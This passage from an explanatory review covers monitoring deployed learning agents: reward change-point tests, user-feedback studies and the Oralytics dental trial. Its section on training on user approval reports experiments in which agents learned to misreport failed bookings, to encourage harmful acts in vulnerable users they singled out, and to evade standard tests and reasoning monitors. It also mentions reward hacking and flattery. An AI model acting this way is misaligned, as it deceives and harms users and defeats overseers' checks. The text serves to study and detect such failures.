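X is the list of rewards, 1 is a list of ones, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each step's reward varies and how closely it moves with the others. The team estimates Σ from episodes recorded while the agent was working well. Using the inverse of Σ gives noisy steps less weight and avoids counting overlapping evidence twice. The test raises an alarm when s is unusually low.

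Suppose an episode has two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and the mean of each reward falls by 1. The mean of their sum falls by 2, which is only 0.2 standard deviations because the sum has a standard deviation of about 10. The formula gives the rewards weights of 1 and 0.01, and the mean of the weighted sum falls by about one standard deviation. A test on the unweighted mean would need about 25 times as many episodes to be equally sensitive.

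Greenberg and Mannor prove that no test is more powerful than theirs if the rewards are normally distributed and fall by the same amount at every step. If the rewards are not normally distributed, their test is still at least as powerful as one based on the mean reward when the record is long enough. Their second version, for falls that affect only some steps, adds up the worst-looking part of the episode.

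Greenberg and Mannor also needed to control false alarms, which become more likely the more often a monitor tests the data. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, but this is far too strict when successive tests share most of their data. They instead build artificial histories by drawing whole episodes at random from the reference recordings, which preserves the dependence within each episode. They run the complete monitoring procedure on every history and set the threshold so that 5% of the histories raise an alarm.

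They tried this on three simulated tasks: HalfCheetah, keeping a pendulum upright, and making a humanoid walk without falling. In each scenario they changed something, such as gravity or the penalty for using force, and ran the tests 100 times. The false alarm rate stayed close to the intended 5% per 30 or 50 episodes. When the penalty for force increased, the new tests detected the drop in reward in every run, usually within a few episodes, while the mean test, CUSUM and Hotelling's test (a standard test for a shift in several averages at once) usually missed it. In the pendulum task, the mean test failed even when the penalty tripled. Some standard tests did worse with ten full episodes than with the first 100 steps of one, because the later steps added more noise than information.

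The weighted test can also fail badly. Lengthening the pendulum's pole lowered some rewards but slightly raised those with the largest weights, which hid the fall. Using the second version together with the mean and Hotelling's test gave reasonable results in every scenario, so this combination is the sensible default.

The method will help more when each episode contains many rewards. A coding assistant scored after every edit could therefore benefit more than a chatbot that receives one rating per conversation, where weighting the rewards within an episode changes nothing. The reference episodes also have to come from the policy in use. About 300 were enough in HalfCheetah, and a busy product could collect that many in minutes. But with a new checkpoint every five hours, episodes recorded before an update come from an outdated policy, and those recorded afterward already include the effects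 of any harm the update did.

Some newer methods monitor signals other than reward. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) tracks how well an agent's actions and observations predict one another. Across 168 disturbances, the median detection delay was 42 observation windows with this method and 184 with reward. A companion paper, *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026), reports that the method detected 89% of disturbances, compared with 44% for reward. Reward adds up results over many steps, so it changes only after failures accumulate. However, the new method raised an alarm if any of four measures crossed its limit, while the reward monitor used one measure with a simple limit of three standard deviations. A comparison with CUSUM or with Greenberg and Mannor's test would be more convincing. Reward is even harder to interpret when several agents are learning, because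 one agent's new policy can change the others' rewards (*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

A team that knows when its model changed can run the old and new versions on the same prompts. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this helps. Suppose both versions answer 2,000 questions, and 118 answers go from right to wrong while 82 go from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by 1.8 percentage points. If both versions get about half the questions right, a test that treats the two scores as independent puts the drop at only 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be noise.

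The 1,800 questions on which the versions agree don't show which is better. If the model had not become worse, each of the other 200 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a fair coin toss. In that case, 118 or more losses would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. With enough questions, Kübler and colleagues could distinguish a drop of 0.3% from noise.

Testing both versions on the same fixed prompts also removes the effect of drift. If live ratings fall but ratings on the fixed prompts do not, this suggests that users or their tasks have changed, although the prompts may not cover whatever went wrong.

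### Changes that a test on reward misses

A test for a fall in reward won't detect reward hacking that makes the reward rise. Adding a second chart for rises, with a threshold of 3.5 on both charts, keeps false alarms at about one a year and delays detection of the fall to 0.68 by less than a day. But after an alarm for a rise, someone still has to check a measure outside the reward. In one case of reward hacking, Cursor's engineers noticed that the rate of edits by their coding model, Composer, was falling.

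Quality scores can also rise while performance falls, even without reward hacking. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes models that became less accurate as a conversation grew longer. Their automatic quality scores rose because their replies became more alike and stayed coherent.

The average reward may also change because someone changed how it is calculated. Suppose 4% of interactions end without a rating, and an engineer changes the score for these from 0.5 to 0. The average drops from 0.70 to 0.68 although the agent behaves exactly as before. The team can check for this by scoring one saved set of interactions under both rules. After such a change, it has to restart the chart with a new baseline. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about real changes, as opposed to changes in scoring: guarantees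 calibrated on the old data may no longer hold after them.

No threshold can fix the problem of delayed outcomes. If a bug in an agent's code takes 30 days to surface, a chart of bugs will detect an increase about 35 days after it began, and an agent updated every five hours will have gone through 168 versions by then. Having experts check a sample of the work straight away is faster but expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reduced the time to an alarm by combining a few human labels with many from another language model, and this helped more when the labelling model was better. The method works only for faults that a reviewer can recognise at the time.

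Average reward can rise because unhappy users leave and stop giving ratings. Suppose a tenth of the 1,000 daily ratings come from unhappy users who average 0.40, while the rest average 0.73. If the unhappy users all leave, the overall average rises from 0.70 to 0.73. The assistant could then get worse for everyone who stayed, lowering their ratings by 0.02, and the average would still be above its old baseline. The team should therefore also chart the number of ratings, which would fall from 1,000 to 900 in this example, and follow a fixed group of users from the day they join, including those who stop coming back.

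## Experiments and user studies on feedback

Charts like those in the previous section can show that ratings have changed, but not what the ratings measure. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out that feedback depends on the state of the person (what they know, how tired they are), the interface and the agent. A monitoring team wants to measure the agent, but the thumbs-up rate can also change when a designer moves the button.

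### Who gives feedback

Very few people rate replies. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chat tool for software developers, found thumbs ratings on only 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations.

The few users who rate replies may not be typical. Suppose 90% of an assistant's replies are good, and people are five times as likely to rate a bad reply as a good one. Only 64% of the ratings will be positive. If the company then adds a pop-up that gets people to rate good and bad replies equally often, the figure will rise to 90% although the assistant hasn't changed.

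Rare ratings also make A/B tests less precise than their size suggests. In Meta's heart experiment, Han and colleagues tested each version on about a million prompts, but only about one reply in a thousand received a heart, so the baseline got about 1,000 hearts. The version with the smaller heart reward got 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. This calculation treats every prompt as independent. If repeat ratings by the same users made the true standard error 8% or 9% larger, the interval would include zero.

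Hearts give some indication of whether users will stay active. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in the share of thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the share of thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. But people who are already keen on the product when they arrive may both leave hearts and come back, and coming back doesn't prove that they benefited.

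Follow-up messages are far more plentiful. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 109 conversations from two public collections and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback on the previous reply. Most of it was negative, such as a correction or a rephrased request. Praise was rare and sometimes misleading, because some users gave it to encourage a model that had gone along with a harmful request.

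Software has to find this feedback before anyone can count it. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, it found 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models probably do better. But a team that switches to one will count more complaints even if users aren't making more, so it should run the new classifier on old conversations too.

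Many complaints also concern one person's wishes, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and only afterwards mentions being vegan. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a language model to sort real complaints, and it classified only 48% as applying to everyone who asked the same question.

### What feedback forms leave out

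In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features. Eight had no way to give feedback on those features. The researchers also asked 24 specialists at the online marketplace eBay to assess a selection of the products' feedback forms, and watched 13 eBay users try a new form.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons worked well for unhelpful replies. But when asked to imagine a more serious problem, such as a harmful response, some participants looked for another way to report it. A low thumbs-down rate is therefore weak evidence that serious problems are rare. Participants also disagreed about what they were rating. When a feature produced both text and a list of products, a thumbs-down could refer to the text, the list or the whole feature.

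Many forms offered a list of reasons after a thumbs-down. The lists always included quality problems, such as inaccuracy, but only sometimes included harm, bias or offensive content. Some used engineers' jargon, such as "overactive refusal". Several products had different forms on phones and the web, and a few accepted feedback only on the web. If users move from the web to phones, the mix of complaints can change for that reason alone.

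Frik and colleagues recommend a visible, labeled pair of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, a separate route for reporting problems, a short list of reasons and an optional text box. They also want companies to explain what they do with the feedback. Participants often couldn't tell similar reasons apart, so the researchers merged some of them, for example into "Offensive or biased". This makes the form easier to use, but a chart of the answers can no longer show bias and rudeness separately.

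The participants were reacting to imagined problems, and the study didn't test whether the new form gets better reports from the public. Even with a better form, users can't report problems they haven't noticed.

### How often users and experts agree

Users may miss problems in the emotional support they receive. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored the replies for soothing, reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the writer about what happened and who was to blame).

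Both personas soothed more than the default. The friend also endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the reverse. Ordinary raters still found the personas about equally helpful. A majority of ordinary raters noticed endorsement in only 60% of the replies where two clinically trained raters had both found it. The majority correctly recognised 86% of the replies without endorsement.

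These error rates would make any trend look smaller. If the share of endorsing replies rose by ten percentage points, the share that ordinary raters flagged would rise by only 10 × (0.60 + 0.86 − 1) = 4.6 points. Helpfulness ratings might not change at all. Chi and colleagues studied only the first reply to each post and didn't measure harm, and the writer of a post is sometimes right about who was to blame. But their result shows that a model can change in a way that clinicians notice and users mostly don't.

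How well users and experts agree seems to depend on the question. In *Substance over Style* (2025), users and three experts answered the same 19 questions about 155 conversations with coaching chatbots. Their agreement was low to moderate, highest on concrete questions about setting goals and lowest on motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change. Users' survey answers may therefore be more reliable about whether the agent helped them set a specific goal than about how well it motivated them.

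### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on the dangers of training on user feedback. Language models played the users, who wanted to discuss a personal problem, book a trip, decide whether to try something harmful such as smoking, or talk about politics. The agent was usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training.

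The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because it doesn't need two replies to the same prompt. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the model and selected those with especially high or low ratings. They then trained the model to make the highly rated replies more probable and the low-rated ones less probable. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

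Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking task, the software always failed, but the user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the agent mentioned it. The agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In the therapy task, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted approval for it.

At first, every simulated user rewarded replies that encouraged harmful plans. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy task more realistic by having only 2% of users reward them. The agent learned to recognise these users from hints about their character in the background information it received, and it encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations with such an agent will see about two harmful ones. The agent scored the same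 as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards:

- **Adding safety examples to the training data.** Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour fell only a little. Scores on the standard tests improved, however, so the model looked safer than it was.
- **Filtering out harmful conversations before training.** A second language model did the filtering. This usually worked better, but in the booking task the agent stopped lying and instead raised doubts about the trip, for example by mentioning the weather. In the therapy and politics tasks, it learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that had passed the filter.

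Asking the agent to reason in private before it replied rarely helped either. The agent usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a monitor who looked only for openly bad intentions in its reasoning would have missed most cases. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

Later evidence from real users confirms the milder part of these findings. The assistants Meta trained on heart reactions became more cheerful and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship conversations. Han and colleagues saw no reward hacking when they read replies from the version with the smaller heart reward, but its share of replies containing "bye" had nearly tripled, to 2.0%, and its helpfulness score had fallen by 4%. OpenAI later said that a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down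 ratings had contributed to the flattery in its April 2025 GPT-4o update. Neither case shows a deployed model singling out vulnerable users, though averages over all users wouldn't reveal this.

Williams and colleagues illustrate the targeting with two nearly identical conversations, one with a user who depends on the chatbot and one with a user who makes their own decisions. A team could test for targeting more directly by running many such pairs on every checkpoint and comparing the advice. The pairs should also vary other details, because the agent still learned to target the weak group when its members weren't described as gullible.

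### Training on what users say next

In a follow-up message, a user can say what was wrong with a reply, which gives more information than a thumbs-down. Studies differ on how much this helps. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite replies that users had complained about, sometimes showing it the complaint, and trained two small models on the results. With complaints from WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with GPT models, showing the complaint led to better scores on a test of short questions but clearly worse scores on a test of longer, more detailed requests (31.8 instead of 51.7 for one of the models). Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

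Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that part of the problem is how researchers score the results. They took 500 good replies and made four copies of each, adding a different kind of error to each copy, such as a swapped name or a reversed condition. A model then revised each copy, once with a simulated user's complaint and once without. They did the same with 1,000 real replies and real complaints. A second model checked whether each revision had fixed the problem, and a judge model compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint.

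| Replies and revising model | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint | Judge preferred the fixed reply when only the complaint led to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted errors, small model | 43% | 78% | 81% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The last column matters most for monitoring because many teams use a language model to compare a new version with the old one, and such a judge may fail to reward a fix that users asked for. This was more likely when a strong model couldn't find the problem by itself.

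The results on real complaints are less certain. The check tested whether a revision had addressed the complaint, which favours the version produced with the complaint available, and users can be wrong. Human reviewers also agreed with the check much less often on real complaints than on planted errors. But the complaints clearly helped on the planted errors, where the correct answers were known.

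In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) used follow-ups for training without a separate reward model. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and objects. The method shows the objection to the same model and recalculates how probable each word of its original reply would have been:

A = log(probability with the follow-up) − log(probability without it)

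If an objection lowers a word's probability from 0.5 to 0.05, A, the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, is −2.3, and training makes that word less likely in similar situations. After training on 14,000 real conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model improved on all five tests, mostly by one to three points. A smaller model gained 8 points on a general test but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard mathematics and coding questions.

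So training on follow-ups can help, at least on tests of general ability. But these tests don't measure flattery, and the method has no obvious protection against it. If a user objects to a correct answer and the model tends to give way, the recalculated probabilities will favour giving way from the start.

### Can users tell whether an update helped?

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) reports a study with 280 online participants and a simple game. An agent moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. Participants corrected its moves, and the software then replaced its policy with whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the corrections. Each participant went through five such updates, and the researchers warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

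The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group was only told that the agent had changed. The other three watched the old and new agents side by side on the board they had just corrected, on a random board, or on the board where the two agents' scores differed most. They then chose which agent to keep.

The choice of board mattered most when an update had made the agent worse across all 18 test boards. Participants who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the board they had corrected chose correctly 42.0% of the time, less often than guessing would give. They had seen the agent improve on that board and apparently assumed it had improved on others too.

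Participants were about equally satisfied with both kinds of comparison. They even rated the familiar board higher at showing how their feedback had changed the agent. Users' preferences are therefore a poor basis for choosing how to explain an update.

A product team could apply this by showing testers the prompts on which two versions of a chatbot differ most. In the game, the known scores for balls and lava made it possible to find the most revealing board. A chatbot has no such score, so the team would have to choose prompts by how different the replies are, without knowing which reply is better. Prompts chosen this way also make the versions look more different than they usually are, so testers should see some random prompts too.

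### When an update changes a personality

An update can also hurt people because they liked the old version. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues of 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about ChatGPT and Replika, a companionship app. They compared posts from the 30 days before and after a major update to each product. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder than its predecessor but also less flattering to users.

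The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "suicide".

People who post on these forums are probably more attached to their chatbots than most users. The researchers classified the language in posts and didn't diagnose anyone. The study also had no comparison group that kept the old version. OpenAI had announced its update in advance and the reaction was smaller, but the two products differ too much to conclude that the warning was the reason.

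Average quality could rise while some people suffer, though the study didn't measure average quality. Suppose an update raises ratings by 0.02 for 98% of users and lowers them by 0.5 for the 2% who were attached to the old personality. The average rises by about 0.01. If the attached users leave and stop rating, the average looks even better.

An update can be justified even if users grieve for the old version. In the British trial described earlier, friendlier chatbots increased attachment without any clear benefit to health, so a company may have good reason to make a chatbot less warm. It can still handle the change with care by announcing it, letting people keep the old version for a while, and tracking signs of distress separately from the average rating. Rolling back the update would restore the old personality, but it would also bring back any problems the update had fixed, and people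 who had grown used to the new version would face a second change.

### What simulated users and volunteers can show

Simulated users let researchers test how a training method responds to a certain kind of feedback without putting anyone at risk, but they can't show how many real people give that feedback. Williams and colleagues chose the 2% figure themselves, and they admit that one of their tasks was unrealistic because its simulated users enjoyed the harmful activity and then gave the agent better ratings. The choice of simulator also matters. For that task, they switched to a different model because the first one didn't behave enough like a person.

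Simulated users can also give more thorough and reliable feedback than real ones. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents on office and research tasks, with feedback only once per task. The simulated user scored the agent's work against a detailed checklist that the agent couldn't see, which the researchers call an "idealized simplification". A real manager has no such checklist, may not reply at all, and may approve a tidy report with wrong numbers in it.

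Researchers ask volunteers for opinions that most users never give. Studies of volunteers are also too small to find rare harms. A sample of 280 people will include about five or six members of a group that makes up 2% of the population, too few to change the average much. If an update harms one user in 10,000, there is a 97% chance that the sample will include no one who is harmed.

The main advantage of experiments with volunteers is random assignment, which, unlike a rise in angry posts, can show that a new version caused a difference. A live A/B test also assigns people at random, and it includes ordinary users in much larger numbers. But a company can't ethically give the public a version that it expects to encourage drug use, so researchers may have to study the worst behaviour in simulation.

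## Clinical trials in which the algorithm keeps learning

A clinical trial can test a learning agent on people who have consented, under a plan that an ethics board has approved. Oralytics, a phone app for people at risk of dental disease, is an unusually well-documented example. Its designers have published the reward formula, the list of alerts and a dated table of faults.

### The Oralytics trial

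Each participant received an electric toothbrush with sensors that recorded their brushing. Before the person's usual morning and evening brushing times, an algorithm decided whether the app should send a prompt. A prompt might announce a small gift or a donation to the person's favourite charity, or give information or feedback about brushing.

Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, describe a pilot with 10 people in spring 2023 and a main trial planned for 70. The main trial enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles and ran from September 2023 to July 2024. About five people joined every two weeks, and each took part for 70 days, which included 140 decisions.

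The algorithm based each decision on whether it was morning or evening, how well the person had brushed over the past week, how many prompts they had received in that time, and whether they had opened the app the day before. It used these to estimate how much a prompt would raise the reward and how uncertain that estimate was. The chance of sending a prompt rose with the likelihood that it would help, but always stayed between 20% and 80%. Every Sunday, it updated its estimates using all the data collected so far.

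All participants shared one model, because 140 decisions are too few to learn much about one person. Trella, Zhang and colleagues later tested this choice in a simulation built from the trial's data (*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial*, 2025). The shared model produced an average brushing score of 69.7 seconds, only slightly higher than the 69.4 seconds for separate models. Sharing a model also complicates monitoring, because one person's corrupted data can change the prompts that everyone receives.

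### How brushing became reward

The reward for each decision was

R = Q − C

Q is the quality of the person's brushing, measured in seconds, and C is the penalty for sending a prompt. C was zero if the app sent nothing. If it sent a prompt, the algorithm subtracted one penalty when the person had both brushed well and received many prompts recently, and another when the number of recent prompts passed a second limit.

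The algorithm needed the penalties because it looked only one step ahead, so it would not account for the way too many prompts can teach people to ignore them. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, tuned the penalties in a simulator before the trial. The designers had data from an earlier study that tracked 32 people's brushing for 28 days, according to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*.

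Suppose someone who already brushes well and has had many prompts brushes for 110 seconds after another prompt and 105 seconds without one. If the penalty for sending the prompt is 20, the rewards are 90 and 105, so the algorithm learns not to prompt this person. The average reward can therefore fall while people are brushing better, because the app is sending more prompts. This is why the researchers kept the raw sensor data and planned to judge the prompts by brushing rather than by reward.

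### Protecting participants and the data

Trella and colleagues' standard, "algorithm fidelity", requires an online algorithm to protect participants and keep the data useful for analysis after the trial. They describe this as the algorithm's responsibility, but in practice the people who build and monitor it are responsible. The term covers only problems that the algorithm causes or controls. A crash in the phone app, for example, belongs to a wider category, system fidelity.

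The software has to record the chance of a prompt on each occasion, as well as whether it sent one, to keep the data usable. Suppose prompts have no effect. On half of all occasions people brush for 40 seconds, and the algorithm sends a prompt 80% of the time. On the other half they brush for 100 seconds, and it sends one 20% of the time. Average brushing is then 52 seconds with a prompt and 88 seconds without, so prompts seem to shorten brushing by 36 seconds. An analyst who knows the chances can correct this by weighting each occasion by one divided by the chance of what happened, whether that was a prompt or no prompt, which brings both averages to 70 seconds.

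The software therefore stored the situation, the chance of a prompt, the decision and the reward, along with random seeds and code versions, so that researchers can rerun the algorithm and reproduce its choices. The 20% and 80% limits also help by ensuring that every kind of situation includes some occasions with a prompt and some without.

### Alerts, limits and fallbacks

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) sorts problems by severity. The examples here combine its guidelines with the more detailed list of alerts in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024).

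| Severity | Meaning | Examples | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Harms participants' experience or the value of the data | No prompts for seven days; a prompt at every decision for seven days; failure to save data | Fix immediately |
| Yellow | Stops the algorithm from learning or choosing normally | Missing or unreadable sensor data; failed weekly update | Email the engineers; less urgent |
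| Green | Could mislead later analysis if nobody records it | A repaired crash with no written record | Record the time, the people affected and the fix |

Many yellow problems would be red without a fallback, a procedure that the team agrees on in advance for when a step fails. Oralytics had three:

1. Every morning the software built a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days, not just for that day. If a phone couldn't get a new schedule, it used the last one it had saved.
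2. If the software couldn't build a schedule, it set the chance of a prompt to 0.5 for every decision.
3. If a person's data were missing or malformed, the software stored what it had but left it out of the weekly update.

The schedule relied less on the algorithm for days further ahead. It used current information for the first day and partly guessed information for the next two weeks, including the assumption that the person hadn't opened the app. After that, the chance of a prompt was 0.5. This is a good fallback because sending a prompt and not sending one are both harmless, and the analyst still knows the chance of each.

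The limits on prompts were loose, since a person crossed one only by receiving no prompts, or a prompt every time, for 14 decisions in a row. Even so, in a working system, someone with a constant 20% chance of a prompt at each decision would go a week without one about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). A crossed limit is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a fault.

Trella and colleagues also describe MiWaves, a similar trial in which an app encouraged 122 young adults to use less cannabis. Its limits were tighter, with an alert if someone received prompts at more than 80% or fewer than 20% of the week's decisions. No breaches were reported in either trial, which is surprising for MiWaves. If each decision had a 50% chance of producing a prompt, about 1.3% of weeks would cross one of the limits, and any other probability would make this more common. With 122 people taking part for about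 four weeks each, there should have been around six alerts. Perhaps the check worked differently from its published description.

### Who watched and who fixed

Every day, Oralytics staff read a dashboard that showed how many prompts were scheduled for each person and whether scheduling had failed. They checked by hand for people with too many or too few prompts, because the engineers had run out of time to automate this before the trial began. If they found any, they contacted the engineers responsible for the algorithm. Most yellow alerts went straight to those engineers by email, with a description of the error and of any fallback the software had used.

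Different teams looked after the algorithm, the phone app and the controller that passed data between them. Trella and colleagues recommend that such teams agree before a trial on who will record which problems. In their haste, they gave Oralytics one broad alert for any failed communication with the controller, so engineers had to spend time finding the cause. The MiWaves team learned from this and wrote more specific alerts, which took longer to build but made faults quicker to fix.

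### What went wrong

The 2025 paper lists these faults in the algorithm's software:

| Fault | Dates | People affected | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's service went down | 16–17 November 2023 and 24–25 January 2024 | 23 in November, 24 in January | Phones used their saved schedules until engineers restarted the service |
| The algorithm couldn't read its database | 30 October and 17 November 2023; 21 February 2024 | 1, 1 and 5 | The software used a 0.5 chance of a prompt; engineers restarted the database but didn't find the cause |
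| The controller failed to supply usable app data | Eight days in November and December 2023 | 1 each day | The software left the data out of the update |

The missing app data had two causes. As more people joined, the algorithm's software sent the controller more requests than it would accept, so the engineers reduced the number. The second cause was data arriving in the wrong format, which the controller's engineers corrected.

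The table covers 109 of about 5,500 participant-days, or 2%, counting each affected person once per day. The saved schedules dealt with 94 of these. Building a 70-day schedule every morning was clearly worth the effort, even to cover a two-day outage.

The more serious problems are missing from that table. Early in the trial, staff noticed on the dashboard that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. They called the engineers for the algorithm and the controller, who found that the algorithm was working correctly. The controller had stopped waiting before all the schedules were ready and had sent some participants blank ones, leaving them without prompts. Its engineers fixed this on the next business day. Trella and colleagues graded the problem green because the fault lay outside the algorithm, but a grade based on the effect on participants would have been red.

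Another engineering fault saved seven participants' data incorrectly, so the 2025 analysis covers only 72 of the 79. A later analysis, *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), leaves out ten participants because synchronisation problems caused the app to send them messages outside their 70 days.

Gullapalli and colleagues also found that many prompts arrived too late. The brushing came first on 47.6% of the 1,808 half-days on which a person both received a prompt and brushed. The app timed its prompts by the brushing times people gave when they joined, which stayed fixed. Some people's routines shifted over the ten weeks, while others had brushed at different times than they reported from the beginning.

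Every component was working as designed, so no alert went off. But a prompt can't improve brushing that has already happened. If a prompt that arrives in time adds 10 seconds, the average gain across those 1,808 half-days would be only about 5 seconds, and the algorithm would learn that prompts are half as useful as they could be. A daily count of late prompts would have revealed the problem within weeks.

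On the first day of the MiWaves trial, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm did not receive this information, and some people received prompts meant for others. Engineers fixed this within a day. The trial's cloud computer also ran out of memory twice, so the team added more memory and a new red alert, which later went off once. When people who had changed time zones missed a check-in, their data sometimes went missing. This affected fewer than 3% of decisions, so the team excluded those decisions and postponed the repair.

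### Testing whether the algorithm learned

These alerts don't cover an algorithm that runs properly but learns the wrong thing, and checking what it has learned requires a different test. Trella and colleagues deliberately limit yellow problems to technical failures, so a poor starting point or a change in the participants doesn't count as one.

*Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) developed one for HeartSteps, an app for people with high blood pressure. Up to five times a day, the app's algorithm decided whether to suggest some physical activity, and its reward depended on the number of steps the person took in the next 30 minutes. For some people, the algorithm predicted a benefit from suggestions on almost every day of the trial. This pattern can arise by chance, even though it looks like successful personalisation, because each prediction reuses all the earlier data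 and a few lucky days at the start can keep the predictions positive for weeks.

The researchers tested this in four steps:

1. They gave each person a score, the share of days on which the algorithm predicted that a suggestion would help. A score of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 counted as apparent personalisation.
2. They fitted a model to each person's step counts, then set the effect of suggestions to zero.
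3. They reran the algorithm from the beginning in this artificial world, keeping the recorded circumstances and the unexplained variation in steps. They did this 500 times.
4. They counted how often a rerun showed at least as much apparent personalisation as the real trial.

If N is the number of people with extreme scores in the real trial and N₁ to N₅₀₀ are the numbers in the reruns, the result is

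p = (number of reruns with Nᵢ ≥ N) / 500

Of the 63 people with enough data, 18 had extreme scores (p ≈ 0.2). This could be due to chance, since an algorithm with nothing to learn would appear to personalise for at least that many people about one time in five.

Counting the two kinds of extreme score separately gave clearer evidence. Suggestions seemed to help consistently for 17 of the 18 people, and no rerun produced that many. They seemed consistently unhelpful for only one person, whereas every rerun had more than one. Ghosh and colleagues also compared each of the 18 with reruns of that person's own data, and 13 stood out from chance. This is fairly good evidence that the algorithm had learned something. However, the separate counts were a refinement of the combined count, and Ghosh and colleagues describe the whole analysis as exploratory, so another trial should check the result.

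The same method can test which facts about a person are useful. The algorithm appeared to treat 39 of 60 people differently depending on how much their step counts had varied over the past week, more than in any rerun. It appeared to adjust to app use for only 4 of 43 people, fewer than chance produced. The designers had expected app use to matter, so this result gives them a reason to measure it differently or drop it.

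The test has two main limits. Its artificial world is only as realistic as the model behind it, and a positive result shows that the algorithm found a difference but doesn't show that anyone became healthier.

### What Oralytics learned

Trella and colleagues applied the method to 16 situations in the Oralytics trial and highlighted three:

| Situation | What the algorithm seemed to learn | Comparison with 500 reruns |
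|---|---|---|
| Evening, poor brushing, few recent prompts, app not opened | A prompt helps | Probably real |
| Morning, nearly ideal brushing, more recent prompts, app opened | A prompt doesn't help | Probably real |
| Morning, poor brushing, more recent prompts, app not opened | A prompt helps | Probably chance |

In the third situation, the predicted benefit rose during the trial, and anyone watching a chart of it would probably have concluded that the algorithm was learning. Reruns in which prompts had no effect produced very similar curves. The two positive findings are plausible, but the researchers judged them by comparing curves, and they tested 16 situations. With a 5% cut-off for each, about one would look real by chance.

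The 2025 paper leaves the main health question, whether prompts improved brushing, to a separate analysis. Researchers can use the trial's data to answer it because the app chose prompts at random with known probabilities. The data give less direct evidence of whether a learning algorithm works better than a coin toss, because everyone in the trial had the learning algorithm.

A second phase is under way, with a control group that uses the toothbrush and app but receives no personalised coaching. Tundra Space's copy of the trial registration, *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, lists 230 participants and a completion date of September 2027. The main outcome, according to Veeva's copy, is the change in how often and how long people brush over 19 weeks.

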